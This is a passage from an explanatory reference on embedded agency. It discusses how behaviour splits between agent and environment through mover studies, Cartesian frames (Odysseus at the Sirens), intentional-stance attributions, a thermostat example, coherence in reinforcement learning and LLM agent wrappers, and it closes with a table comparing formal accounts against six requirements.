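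The captain's contribution depends on his skill and knowledge as well as on how much he wants to go to Ithaca. The stranger may have no interest in the place, or he may be a poor sailor. To find out which, the observer could offer him a large reward for getting there. If his share on the strange ship rose from 0.10 to 0.80, most of the original difference between the two captains on that ship would have come from what they wanted. If it stayed at 0.10 although he was eager for the reward, he probably lacks the skill or knowledge to get there.

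Moving an agent can also take away whatever enables it to pursue its goals. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) contrasts a ball he kicks across a car park with himself walking to his car. The wind might blow the ball off course, but he would allow for the wind and walk around any children in his way. He argues that whatever keeps an agent moving toward its goals in one kind of environment can prevent it from reaching them in another. Someone who relies on detailed plans, for example, may do well where other people's plans are stable and there is money to deal with surprises, but achieve little in a failed state. So even if Odysseus had managed only 0.20 on the strange ship, he might still have wanted to get home as much as ever.

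### People who move

Economists can't assign people to cities, but they can study people who move. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied why Americans in different states buy different brands of the same everyday products. They combined data on the purchases of 38,098 households in 238 product categories from 2006 to 2008 with a survey of where people were born and when they moved. In each category, they measured the best-selling brand's share of purchases of the top two brands. This share averaged 0.63, with a typical standard deviation of 0.15 across states.

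They then compared people who had moved with people who had always lived in the old state or the new one:

$$\beta=\frac{y-\mu_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}}}.$$

Here $y$ is the top brand's share of a mover's purchases, and each $\mu$ is that brand's average share among lifelong residents. $\beta$ would be 1 on average if only current prices, advertising and availability mattered, and 0 if only early experience mattered.

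When people move to another state, about 60 per cent of the gap between their brand purchases and those of lifelong residents closes immediately. For example, if lifelong residents buy the top brand 50 per cent of the time in the old state and 70 per cent in the new one, a new arrival buys it about 62 per cent of the time. The remaining gap takes more than 20 years to halve, which would bring this person to 66 per cent, and is still detectable after 50 years. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) attribute about 40 per cent of the variation between states to lasting brand preferences.

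These preferences seem to come from experience in the old state. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that a person's old state did not predict which brands they bought when those brands had appeared only after the move. This also makes it less likely that movers had unusual tastes to begin with. Only 226 of the people studied had moved within the previous two years, but their purchases before moving resembled those of other people in their old state and changed by about the expected amount afterwards.

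The study suggests that an observer may have to wait decades for old habits to fade. A year after a move, most of the remaining 40 per cent would look like a fixed taste, even though much of it would eventually disappear. Bronnenberg and colleagues also use "brand preferences" to include what people have learned or believe about quality. Someone who keeps buying a familiar coffee may like its taste or may wrongly think the local brand is worse, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

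Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, applied the same idea to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. In 2010, Medicare spent an average of \$14,423 per person in Miami and \$7,819 in Minneapolis, adjusted for age, sex and race. Patients in Miami might be sicker or want more treatment, or doctors there might provide more treatment to the same patients. To find out, the researchers followed a 20 per cent sample of patients, about 13 million people, from 1998 to 2008 and corrected for regional differences in prices.

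When patients moved, their use of care changed by about half the difference between the two areas. The change came in the year of the move, with little change beforehand and no steady drift towards local levels afterwards. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that patients account for 47 per cent of the difference between areas with above-median and below-median use, and places account for the rest. The patients' share was larger for kinds of care they have more say in, such as preventive care, and smaller for diagnostic tests and hospital stays.

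The 47 per cent measures what patients bring with them, which includes their health as well as their preferences. If the correlations with measured health are causal, health could explain about half of that share. Health that the records don't capture may explain some of the rest. The patients were all over 65, so earlier surroundings may have shaped what they brought with them. Finkelstein and colleagues find little sign of habits over the years they studied but can't rule out habits formed much earlier in life.

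### Do the contributions add up?

The mover studies depend on an assumption that fails for Odysseus and the stranger. Finkelstein and colleagues assume that patient and place make separate contributions to the logarithm of the care a patient uses:

$$\log(\text{care})=\alpha_i+\gamma_j+\text{other terms}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is specific to the patient and $\gamma_j$ to the place, while the other terms allow for age, year and changes common to everyone who moves. In one of their examples, patients have one or two chronic conditions, and spending per condition is \$5,000 in one place and \$10,000 in another. Moving to the more expensive place adds \$5,000 for a patient with one condition and \$10,000 for a patient with two, but doubles spending on both. The logarithm of spending therefore rises by the same amount for each, and the assumption holds.

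It wouldn't hold for the two ships, because Odysseus's ship multiplies his share of days on course by about 1.1 but multiplies the stranger's by 6. A study that followed only Odysseus as he moved to the strange ship would find that his share fell by 0.10, and would attribute 12 per cent of the 0.85 difference to the ships. A study that followed only the stranger as he moved to Odysseus's ship would attribute 59 per cent to them.

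This suggests checking the assumption by comparing moves in opposite directions. Finkelstein and colleagues found that patients' care changed by about as much whether they moved to areas with more care or less. Bronnenberg and colleagues, who also treat current surroundings and past experience as separate influences, found that the immediate change in purchases was about the same regardless of people's age when they moved. Both results support the assumption, at least for the average person. They don't show that it holds for everyone, since unusually strong and unusually weak responses could cancel out.

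People also choose when and where to move. If patients whose health suddenly gets worse tend to move to areas with more care, the estimated effect of those areas will include treatment that the patients would have needed anyway. Finkelstein and colleagues see little sign of this but can't rule it out. They also assume that a new place would affect people who stayed where they were the same way it affects people who moved. That is hard to check for someone like the commuter, whose routine has never changed.

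Moving one person leaves a place mostly unchanged, but moving many people would change it. Finkelstein and colleagues warn that if patients were spread randomly across the country, doctors and hospitals would gradually adapt to their new patients. The study's estimates leave out this adjustment. When people and places have long shaped each other, how much each contributes can therefore depend on whether one person moves or everyone does.

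### Moving the cheese and setting the task

An observer who can vary an agent's surroundings can also measure how closely its behaviour follows a particular goal. Suppose that the mouse can see the cheese before it chooses, and that it heads for the cheese on a share $m$ of days, where $m$ is at least one half. The observer compares two predictions of its choice each day. One is a coin toss, and the other is that the mouse will head for the cheese with probability $m$. On average, the second prediction is better by

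$$1+m\log_2 m+(1-m)\log_2(1-m)$$

bits a day. The score is 1 if the mouse always heads for the cheese and 0 if it does so half the time.

Two mice each head for the cheese on 90 per cent of days. One looks for the cheese but makes a mistake one day in ten. The other always turns right, and the cheese is on the right nine days in ten. Both score 0.53 bits, and watching them for longer in the same surroundings won't change that. If the observer starts putting the cheese on each side equally often, the first mouse still scores 0.53, but the second drops to 0.

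The second mouse might go right out of habit, or because it likes the right-hand square. Changing the ice can distinguish these explanations, but moving the cheese can't. If the ice usually carries the mouse opposite to the direction it chooses, a mouse that likes the right-hand square should learn to choose left. A mouse with only a habit will keep choosing right, though the observer again has to allow time for learning.

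The observer can also give the agent a known goal and use its choices to find out what it believes. Suppose Odysseus wants a prize, and ten ships are about to attempt a dangerous strait. The prize will be in the north harbour if more than $k$ of them get through, and in the south harbour otherwise. He has to set off before the ships do, so the direction he first steers shows which result he thinks is more likely.

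The observer repeats the task with different values of $k$. If Odysseus turns north whenever $k$ is 6 or less and south whenever it is 7 or more, he is acting as if each ship has between a 65 and a 74 per cent chance of getting through, assuming he treats the ships as independent. With a hundred ships instead of ten, the observer could narrow this range to about one percentage point. With only one ship, the observer would learn only whether Odysseus thinks it has a better than even chance.

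In this way, an observer can recover part of an agent's model of the world from its policy, provided that the agent pursues the goals it is given and is good at choosing between them. An agent that does well at many such tasks must act on nearly correct probabilities, whether or not anyone can find them represented inside it. The method recovers what the agent expects to happen, but by itself it doesn't reveal what the agent would want without an assigned task.

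It could still help explain the results of moving Odysseus to another ship. Suppose the observer gives him similar tasks there and finds that he expects the new ship to turn as quickly as his own. His drop from 0.95 to 0.85 may then come from a mistaken belief, and he should improve as he learns how the ship handles. If his expectations are already accurate, the ship may be harder to keep on course, and the drop would give no reason to think he had become less eager to get home.

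## What must a formal account of embedded agency say about the boundary?

An observer who swaps captains between ships already knows which is the captain and which is the ship. A formal theory of agents that are part of their world has to explain where the boundary between agent and environment comes from, and what changes when someone draws it elsewhere. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who study agents that learn from reward usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's action, but have no agreed model of the agent. The paper lists the boundary among the topics that such a model could clarify.

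### A table of choices

Garrabrant, who had described the problems of embedded agents with Demski, later proposed a way to draw the line without treating it as a fact about the world. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), he starts with a set $W$ of possible worlds and adds a division between agent and environment on top of it. He calls each such division a *Cartesian frame*. It consists of a set $A$ of ways the agent can choose to be, a set $E$ of ways the environment can be, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair:

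$$\cdot : A\times E\to W.$$

A frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and a possible world in each cell. It lists what the agent could do, but not what the agent wants or is likely to do.

Suppose Odysseus's ship has reached the Sirens and nobody has tied him up. He can stay aboard or jump. His crew can row on or, if the wax falls out of their ears, turn towards the song and wreck the ship.

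| Odysseus untied | Crew row on | Crew turn |
|---|---|---|
| Stays aboard | Sails past | Wrecked |
| Jumps | Lost | Lost |

An agent can *ensure* a set of outcomes if at least one row contains only outcomes in that set. It can *prevent* the set if at least one row contains no outcomes in it, and it *controls* the set if it can do both. Odysseus is lost if he jumps and remains with the ship if he stays, whether it sails past or breaks up. He therefore controls whether he remains with the ship, but he can't ensure that he sails past, because the crew may turn.

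The rope removes the second row.

| Odysseus tied | Crew row on | Crew turn |
|---|---|---|
| Stays aboard | Sails past | Wrecked |

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) calls this operation *committing* and calls the man with fewer options a *subagent* of the man with more. The tied Odysseus can still ensure that he remains with the ship, but he can no longer prevent it, so he controls nothing. Committing only removes rows, so it never lets an agent ensure anything new, and these two tables show only what Odysseus loses by being tied.

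The tables miss the benefit of the rope because they treat staying aboard as an option Odysseus is free to take, but he won't take it. To show the benefit, we have to draw the boundary between agent and environment through Odysseus himself. The agent is Odysseus at time 0, who chooses whether to ask for the rope, and the environment includes what his later self would do if free. To keep the table small, we assume that the crew row on.

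| Odysseus at time 0 | Later self would stay | Later self would jump |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the rope | Sails past | Sails past |
| Stays free | Sails past | Lost |

If Odysseus asks to be tied up now, he ensures that he sails past the Sirens instead of leaving the result to his later self, who is treated here as somebody else. Garrabrant and colleagues call treating the later self this way *externalizing*, because it moves part of an agent's choice into the environment. Their usual example is a team, where the other members are part of the environment for each player. Paglieri's game between Odysseus's earlier and later selves has the same structure. So the rope gives Odysseus new power only if he counts his later self as part of his environment rather than as himself.

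*Internalizing* moves the boundary the other way. If we count the crew as part of the agent, the agent chooses whether to row on or turn. If we also count the rope, the agent can choose to untie it, which restores the option of jumping. Nothing in the environment can then vary, so the table has one column.

| Odysseus, rope and crew | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Keep him tied and row on | Sails past |
| Keep him tied and turn | Wrecked |
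| Untie him, and he jumps | Lost |

This larger agent can ensure any of the three outcomes. If a squall could sink the ship, the squall would need its own column, and the agent could then ensure only that the ship sails past unless a squall strikes.

Frames also define observation in terms of choice. An agent can observe whether something is true if, for any two of its options, it has a further option of doing the first if the thing is true and the second if it isn't. Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both observe and control the same thing, provided that the table has at least one column. When Odysseus is tied to the mast, he has one option, so every conditional plan he could make is that same option, and he counts as observing everything and controlling nothing. If the agent is instead Odysseus together with his rope and crew, it controls everything and observes nothing that could have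 gone either way. The ship and the people on it are the same in both cases. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts that this sounds odd and explains that "observing" here means being able to make one's choices depend on something, not looking at it.

What an agent controls also depends on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose they record only whether Odysseus lives or dies. If he is untied and stays, he may live or die, depending on the crew, and if he jumps, he dies. He can still ensure his own death, but he no longer controls anything, because the worlds no longer record whether he remained with the ship. Garrabrant and colleagues treat this as moving to a *coarse* version of the same worlds, and give rules for translating a frame from one level of detail to another.

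These operations show exactly what follows from redrawing the boundary, which makes frames useful for comparing descriptions of the same ship. Frames don't help an observer find agents, because somebody has to supply the possible worlds and the first division between agent and environment. They also contain no probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for later work, so a frame can't express how likely the crew are to turn.

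### What a preference can be about

Another approach keeps the boundary fixed and examines which side of it the agent cares about. A *Cartesian world model* contains states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states, and actions. The environment produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. A preference may concern any of these four, or a mixture of them.

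Four sailors might all steer for Ithaca for different reasons. The first wants to be there, the second wants to see it, the third wants to feel at home, and the fourth likes pushing the tiller in that direction. An ordinary voyage doesn't distinguish them. If someone offered each of them a perfect illusion of Ithaca, the second sailor should accept it and the first should refuse. A drug that made a man feel at home anywhere should tempt the third.

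Even these offers don't settle what the sailor wants. A sailor who refuses the illusion may care only about what he sees, but hate seeing himself accept an illusion. We can usually rewrite a preference about the world as a preference about experiences in this way, by adding exceptions wherever the two would lead to different choices. A preference for being in Ithaca needs no such exceptions. Its simplicity is a reason to attribute it to him, but his behaviour fits both preferences. We also learn nothing from making the offers to a sailor who doesn't understand them. If he has no idea that his eyes can deceive him, he will act the same way whether he wants to be in Ithaca or only to see it.

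Some behaviour seems to rule out a type of preference. An agent that does different things at different times can't simply prefer one action to all others. In a world with a single switch, an agent that flips the switch every minute can't simply prefer it to be on or prefer it to be off, because it could have left the switch in the position it liked. A ferryman who crosses between Ithaca and the mainland every day, though he could stop on either shore, isn't just trying to be on one of them.

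This argument leaves out an agent that cares about nothing. If every state of the switch is worth zero to the agent, every way of behaving is optimal, including flipping the switch forever. Ng and Russell ran into the same problem when they tried to infer rewards from behaviour. So a single record of what an agent did cannot rule out any type of preference.

We can repair the argument by assuming that the agent is never indifferent between any two possible histories. That might hold for someone with complicated tastes in a very simple world, but it is less believable for a man who wants only to reach Ithaca and doesn't mind what happens to most other things. We could also repair it by finding every course of action that the agent would consider equally good. A record of constant flipping doesn't show that an indifferent agent would be just as happy to leave the switch alone. Either way, we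 must also assume that the preference doesn't depend on the time, because an agent that wants the switch on in even minutes and off in odd ones will flip it every minute too.

Preferences can also concern the links between the four kinds of thing, including the agent's own way of deciding. Odysseus might want to be a man who keeps his word, whatever the consequences. What this preference covers depends on the boundary. If he comes to think of the crew as part of himself, then "how I decide" includes how they respond to orders, which used to be a fact about his surroundings. If he identified himself with the whole world, all his preferences about himself would also be preferences about the world. A Cartesian world model can describe the preference before and after the boundary moves, but it has no rule for how the move should affect the preference.

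### When the world runs the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the separation between agent and environment that AIXI depends on. It defines a measure of intelligence for an agent that the environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and space. The paper first has the agent share its storage with the environment, so the environment can rewrite what the agent remembers or wants. It then has the environment perform all of the agent's computations as well, so thinking takes time and happens somewhere, and the environment can interrupt it.

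A simplified notation shows what this does to the boundary. Let $m$ be what is in the agent's memory and $e$ the state of everything else. A dualistic model has a separate rule for each:

$$m'=g(m,e),\qquad e'=h(e,m).$$

The first rule, $g$, belongs to the agent, and nothing in the world can change it. When the environment does all the computing, there is one rule for one state:

$$x'=F(x),$$

where $x$ includes the agent's memory, its way of thinking and the rest of the world.

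The single rule describes Odysseus more accurately, and it makes his preferences about himself easy to express, since his hands and memories are parts of $x$ just as Ithaca is. But nothing in $F$ marks any part of $x$ as the agent. The rule would be the same whether we drew the boundary at Odysseus's skin, at the ship's rail or around the whole fleet. Anyone who wants to measure the agent's intelligence or find out what it wants still has to specify which part they mean. Embedding the agent removes a false assumption about how the world works, but that assumption also fixed the boundary, which the observer now has to choose.

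### Several goals for one policy

Goals and surroundings are hard to separate even when the observer knows everything about how a system behaves. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start with a system's complete policy, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, and ask which goals and beliefs an observer could consistently attribute to it. Following Dennett, they treat these attributions as a way of describing the system and don't ask whether it is truly an agent.

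Each attribution takes the form of a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary environment with a success signal that the system can't perceive. An attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximizes its chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The attribution specifies the goal and the environment together and doesn't depend on the system's actual surroundings. In most inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the observer knows the environment and infers only the goal.

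The mouse on the ice shows how different these pairs can be. If it has one try, can't see the cheese, and always chooses to go right, three attributions fit its behavior equally well.

| Goal | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of moving the way it chose | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Find the cheese | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
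| Avoid the cheese | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The mouse may want the cheese and expect it on the right. It may want the cheese, expect it on the left, and expect the ice to carry it left when it sets off to the right. Or it may want to avoid the cheese and expect it on the left. Setting off to the right is the best choice in all three cases, and by the same margin. An experimenter who moved the cheese or changed the ice could tell these possibilities apart only if the mouse noticed the change and she knew what it had noticed.

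McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. They also show that a policy is the single best response to some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. To show that every deterministic policy qualifies, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from the policy permanently rules out success. On this attribution, Odysseus steers west because he believes any other course would bring a permanent curse. The same construction works for a stone. An observer therefore can't identify agents by looking for behaviour that is uniquely best for some goal, because every deterministic system has that property.

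Their framework also shows that what an agent appears to believe can depend on what it wants. Suppose a captain has to get one message to a harbour at night, and can't tell whether his first attempt worked. There is a 90 per cent chance that it did, in which case sailing north would deliver a second copy. If it failed, only sailing south will deliver the message. He should sail south, because if the first message arrived, nothing he does now matters. An observer who assumed that he wanted to deliver a message on this trip even if the first had arrived would conclude that he thought the first attempt had probably failed, when he gives that only a 10 per cent chance.

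McGregor and colleagues call the matching rule for updating beliefs *value-laden filtering*. The system updates on what it has perceived, as Bayes' rule requires, and also on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. The observer can avoid this assumption by changing the goal so that only the first success counts. The captain then updates in the ordinary way and keeps his 90 per cent. Both descriptions fit everything he does. The rule can also fail for systems with very limited memory, whose best policy is sometimes to choose at random.

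The curse that never lifts is obviously a poor explanation of Odysseus's steering, but McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify it as worse than any other. They suspect that doing so will involve the limits on what a system can compute. The framework also doesn't help with the boundary, because it takes the system's inputs and outputs as given.

### The thermostat and the room

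If the models don't fix the boundary, perhaps it is always the observer's choice. Abel and colleagues defend a similar view in arguing that agency depends on a reference frame. In one of their examples, taken from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may use it to feel the way or to push things, and we might count the stick as part of the person depending on the activity. In another, a learning program processes its input through several layers of a neural network. We can draw the boundary around all of the layers, or only around the last few and treat the rest as part of the environment. Important quantities, including the best policy, can change with that choice.

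They make the same argument about whether a system adapts. A thermostat that turns on the heater whenever the room is cold adapts in the sense that its output changes with the room, but not by a stricter standard that requires its rule to change. The system alone doesn't determine which standard to use.

Every Cartesian frame has a *dual*, which swaps the rows with the columns so that the environment becomes the agent, and nothing in the table favours one version over the other. With the thermostat, too, either side of the boundary could be described as in control. Suppose that a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, that the heater produces 5,000 watts, and that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room loses 2,000 watts, so the heater runs 40 per cent of the time. We usually say that the thermostat controls the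 room's temperature, but we could also say that the room controls the heater. If somebody blocks the heater for an hour, the room cools, which makes the heater run continuously until the room is warm again and then return to running 40 per cent of the time.

In constant weather, the two descriptions work equally well. They come apart when something changes.

| Change | Room temperature | Time the heater runs |
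|---|---|---|
| None | 20 degrees | 40% |
| It is −5 degrees outside | 20 degrees | 50% |
| Insulation halves the heat loss | 20 degrees | 20% |
| Somebody sets the thermostat to 18 | 18 degrees | 36% |

The temperature returns to 20 degrees after a change in the weather or the walls, and settles at a different level only when somebody resets the thermostat. The heater's 40 per cent changes in all three cases. Someone who thinks the thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees will therefore predict more, from a shorter description, than someone who thinks the room keeps the heater at 40 per cent. The second person could reply that the room's target is whatever share of heating balances the heat loss at the thermostat's setting. This makes the right predictions, but only by including the thermostat's target in the room's.

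So some frames are better than others, even if an observer has to choose one. The better frame needn't contain an agent in every sense. Neither the thermostat nor the room would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agents on its own. The comparison supports only the claim that the thermostat's side of the boundary is the more useful place to look for the source of the 20 degrees.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary but leave open how an observer should choose one. They suggest building on Dennett's idea that certain systems are most usefully understood as agents, which could lead to a rule for selecting frames by how well they predict or explain. If such a rule exists, the choice isn't arbitrary in the sense that any frame would do. They could reply that someone still has to choose which changes the frames should predict. An observer who considered only short interruptions,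 for example, would find the heater's 40 per cent much more stable.

The reply is right, but the choice of list depends on what the observer wants to know. A shipwright who plans to replace the rudder needs a frame in which the rudder is separate from the man who holds it. Someone who wants to predict where Odysseus would sail in another ship needs a frame that excludes the whole ship. Either can choose the wrong frame for the purpose and discover the mistake by making the change. A long, settled routine, like a room where nothing ever varies, lets several frames predict equally well, so the observer has no reason to prefer one.

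### Making the coupling basic

A theory could start with the fit between agent and environment, rather than starting with the two separately and asking how they interact. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, propose this for agents that learn from reward. Like Kirsh, they ask why agents arrange their surroundings before acting in them. Tidying a workspace brings no reward by itself, and an ordinary learning program has trouble connecting it with rewards that come much later. They argue that agents therefore need a second drive besides reward, which they call *coherence*, towards a good coupling between agent and environment.

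They locate the boundary inside a standard formula. Many learning programs calculate the value of an action by multiplying *features*, which describe how the environment appears, by *weights*, which express what the agent values. Harutyunyan and colleagues treat the features as outside the agent and the weights as inside. They then let both be complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. For a feature $\phi$ with angle $\theta_\phi$ and a weight $w$ with angle $\theta_w$, the product is

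$$w^*\phi=|w||\phi|\left[\cos(\theta_\phi-\theta_w)+i\sin(\theta_\phi-\theta_w)\right],$$

where $w^*$ is $w$ with its angle reversed. The real part is the value that the agent tries to increase. The imaginary part measures how far agent and environment are out of step. If both numbers have size 1 and their angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part is 0.5 and the imaginary part has size 0.87. When the angles match, the real part rises to 1 and the imaginary part disappears. An agent that brings the two into line therefore gains value without receiving any additional reward.

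This describes the cook and her kitchen after ten years rather well, but it also repeats the observer's problem. The product depends only on the difference between the two angles, so the cook can remove a difference of 60 degrees either by getting used to the kitchen, which turns $w$, or by rearranging it, which turns $\phi$. If both angles then turn by the same amount, as when the cook's tastes and her kitchen change together over the years, the product doesn't change. So a perfect fit doesn't show whether the cook or the kitchen changed to produce it, just as the log-odds of steering west didn't show how much came from desire and how much from wind.

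Harutyunyan and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They argue that because Otto's notebook can contribute to coherence either as a feature or as part of the agent, it no longer matters whether the notebook is part of his mind or merely connected to it. The distinction may not matter for predicting how well Otto gets to the museum, but it does matter for predicting what he would do in another city after losing the notebook. They present the proposal as a sketch and leave algorithms to later work. One difficulty is that complex numbers can't be ranked, so a program can't simply choose the action with the highest value.

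Some current AI systems have a sharp boundary inside the agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents in which a large language model, trained at first to predict text, proposes actions and a separate program, the wrapper, carries them out. The wrapper also fixes which tools the model may use, what goes into its memory, how often it retries and when it stops. The same model can be reliable in one wrapper and erratic in another. If such an agent always gives up after three failed attempts, an observer can't tell whether the model learned to give up or the wrapper imposes a limit. To find out, she would have to run the model in a different wrapper. The paper compares three designs: one in which people keep control and use the model as an adviser, one in which the model and the wrapper share control, and one in which a single trained system does nearly everything. It predicts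 a drift towards the last design, because training agents on the results of their actions moves rules about stopping and retrying out of the wrapper and into the model. The agent could then still give up after three attempts, but because of its training rather than a limit in the wrapper.

### Six requirements

The six requirements below are this reference's own, as are the judgements in the table. The requirements come from cases where a long shared history causes trouble for an observer.

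A formal account should derive the boundary rather than assume it. Markov blankets and Kenton and colleagues' experiments partly do this, but both start from variables that somebody has chosen.

A formal account should also let the boundary change over time and depend on the timescale considered. During one afternoon at sea, the crew's training is a fixed part of Odysseus's surroundings. Over ten years, he creates that training and has to renew it as men leave and others join. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) builds a theory of biological agency on this kind of difference. In that theory, the constraints that make up a living thing act, decay and grow back at different rates, so any claim that something is an agent has to specify a timescale.

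Some regularities in an agent's behavior have a source both in the agent and in its surroundings. Inga has the right museum in her memory and in her notebook, and either would be enough to get her there. A formal account should be able to represent both sources without attributing the behavior entirely to whichever one comes first in the analysis.

A formal account should also define what counts as the same agent in different surroundings. When Odysseus boards a strange ship, he brings his body and his habits, and perhaps his charts and his boatswain. Until we know which of these are part of the agent, the question of what he would do on another ship has no definite answer.

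Agents have preferences about their own parts and tools, so a formal account should allow for such preferences. The cook may want to keep her small pan even if a new one would work better, and Odysseus may want never to be a man who struggles at a mast again.

Finally, an account should specify when no division is warranted. In the experiment with two captains and two ships, Odysseus's share of the difference depended on whether the observer changed the captain or the ship first, so sometimes there is no single share to report.

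| Requirement | Cartesian frames | Cartesian world models | Space-time embedding | Goals with imagined environments | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives the boundary | No | No | No | No | No |
| Moves it with time and timescale | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Handles regularities carried by both sides | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Identifies the same agent elsewhere | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
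| Allows preferences about own parts and tools | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Says when no division is warranted | No | No | No | No | No |

Cartesian frames can compare Odysseus before and after he is tied up, but they don't measure how long anything lasts. Orseau and Ring's embedding lets the world change the agent over time, but it has no rule for moving the boundary when it does. A single state for the whole world can hold both Inga's memory and her notebook, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. The coherence formula, which measures how well two sides fit together, doesn't show this either.

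Three of the models partly address how to identify an agent in new surroundings. McGregor and colleagues define a policy for every possible sequence of inputs, so we can place the same policy in any environment with the same inputs and outputs. A strange ship may not have them, and after ten years aboard it Odysseus would respond differently anyway. In a Cartesian world model, we can keep the agent's way of deciding and replace everything outside it, which raises the same difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues define a translation between frames that matches the options in one with options in another. In their example, a driver knows a seaside road and a highway, and then discovers a third road through the countryside. The translation shows that her old options are still available, but it would show the same for a different driver with those options.

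Cartesian frames suggest how an account might meet the last requirement. Their operations let an observer list several boundaries for the same ship and ask the same question under each. The answer to whether the ship can sail past the Sirens is the same under every boundary, but the answer to whether the agent can ensure this varies. Odysseus can't ensure it alone, tied or untied, but he can if we count the crew as part of him. An account could give a single answer only when the answer is the same under every reasonable boundary, and otherwise report that it depends on the boundary. None of these models limits which boundaries are reasonable, and the account would need such a limit because an agent that includes the whole world can ensure anything possible.
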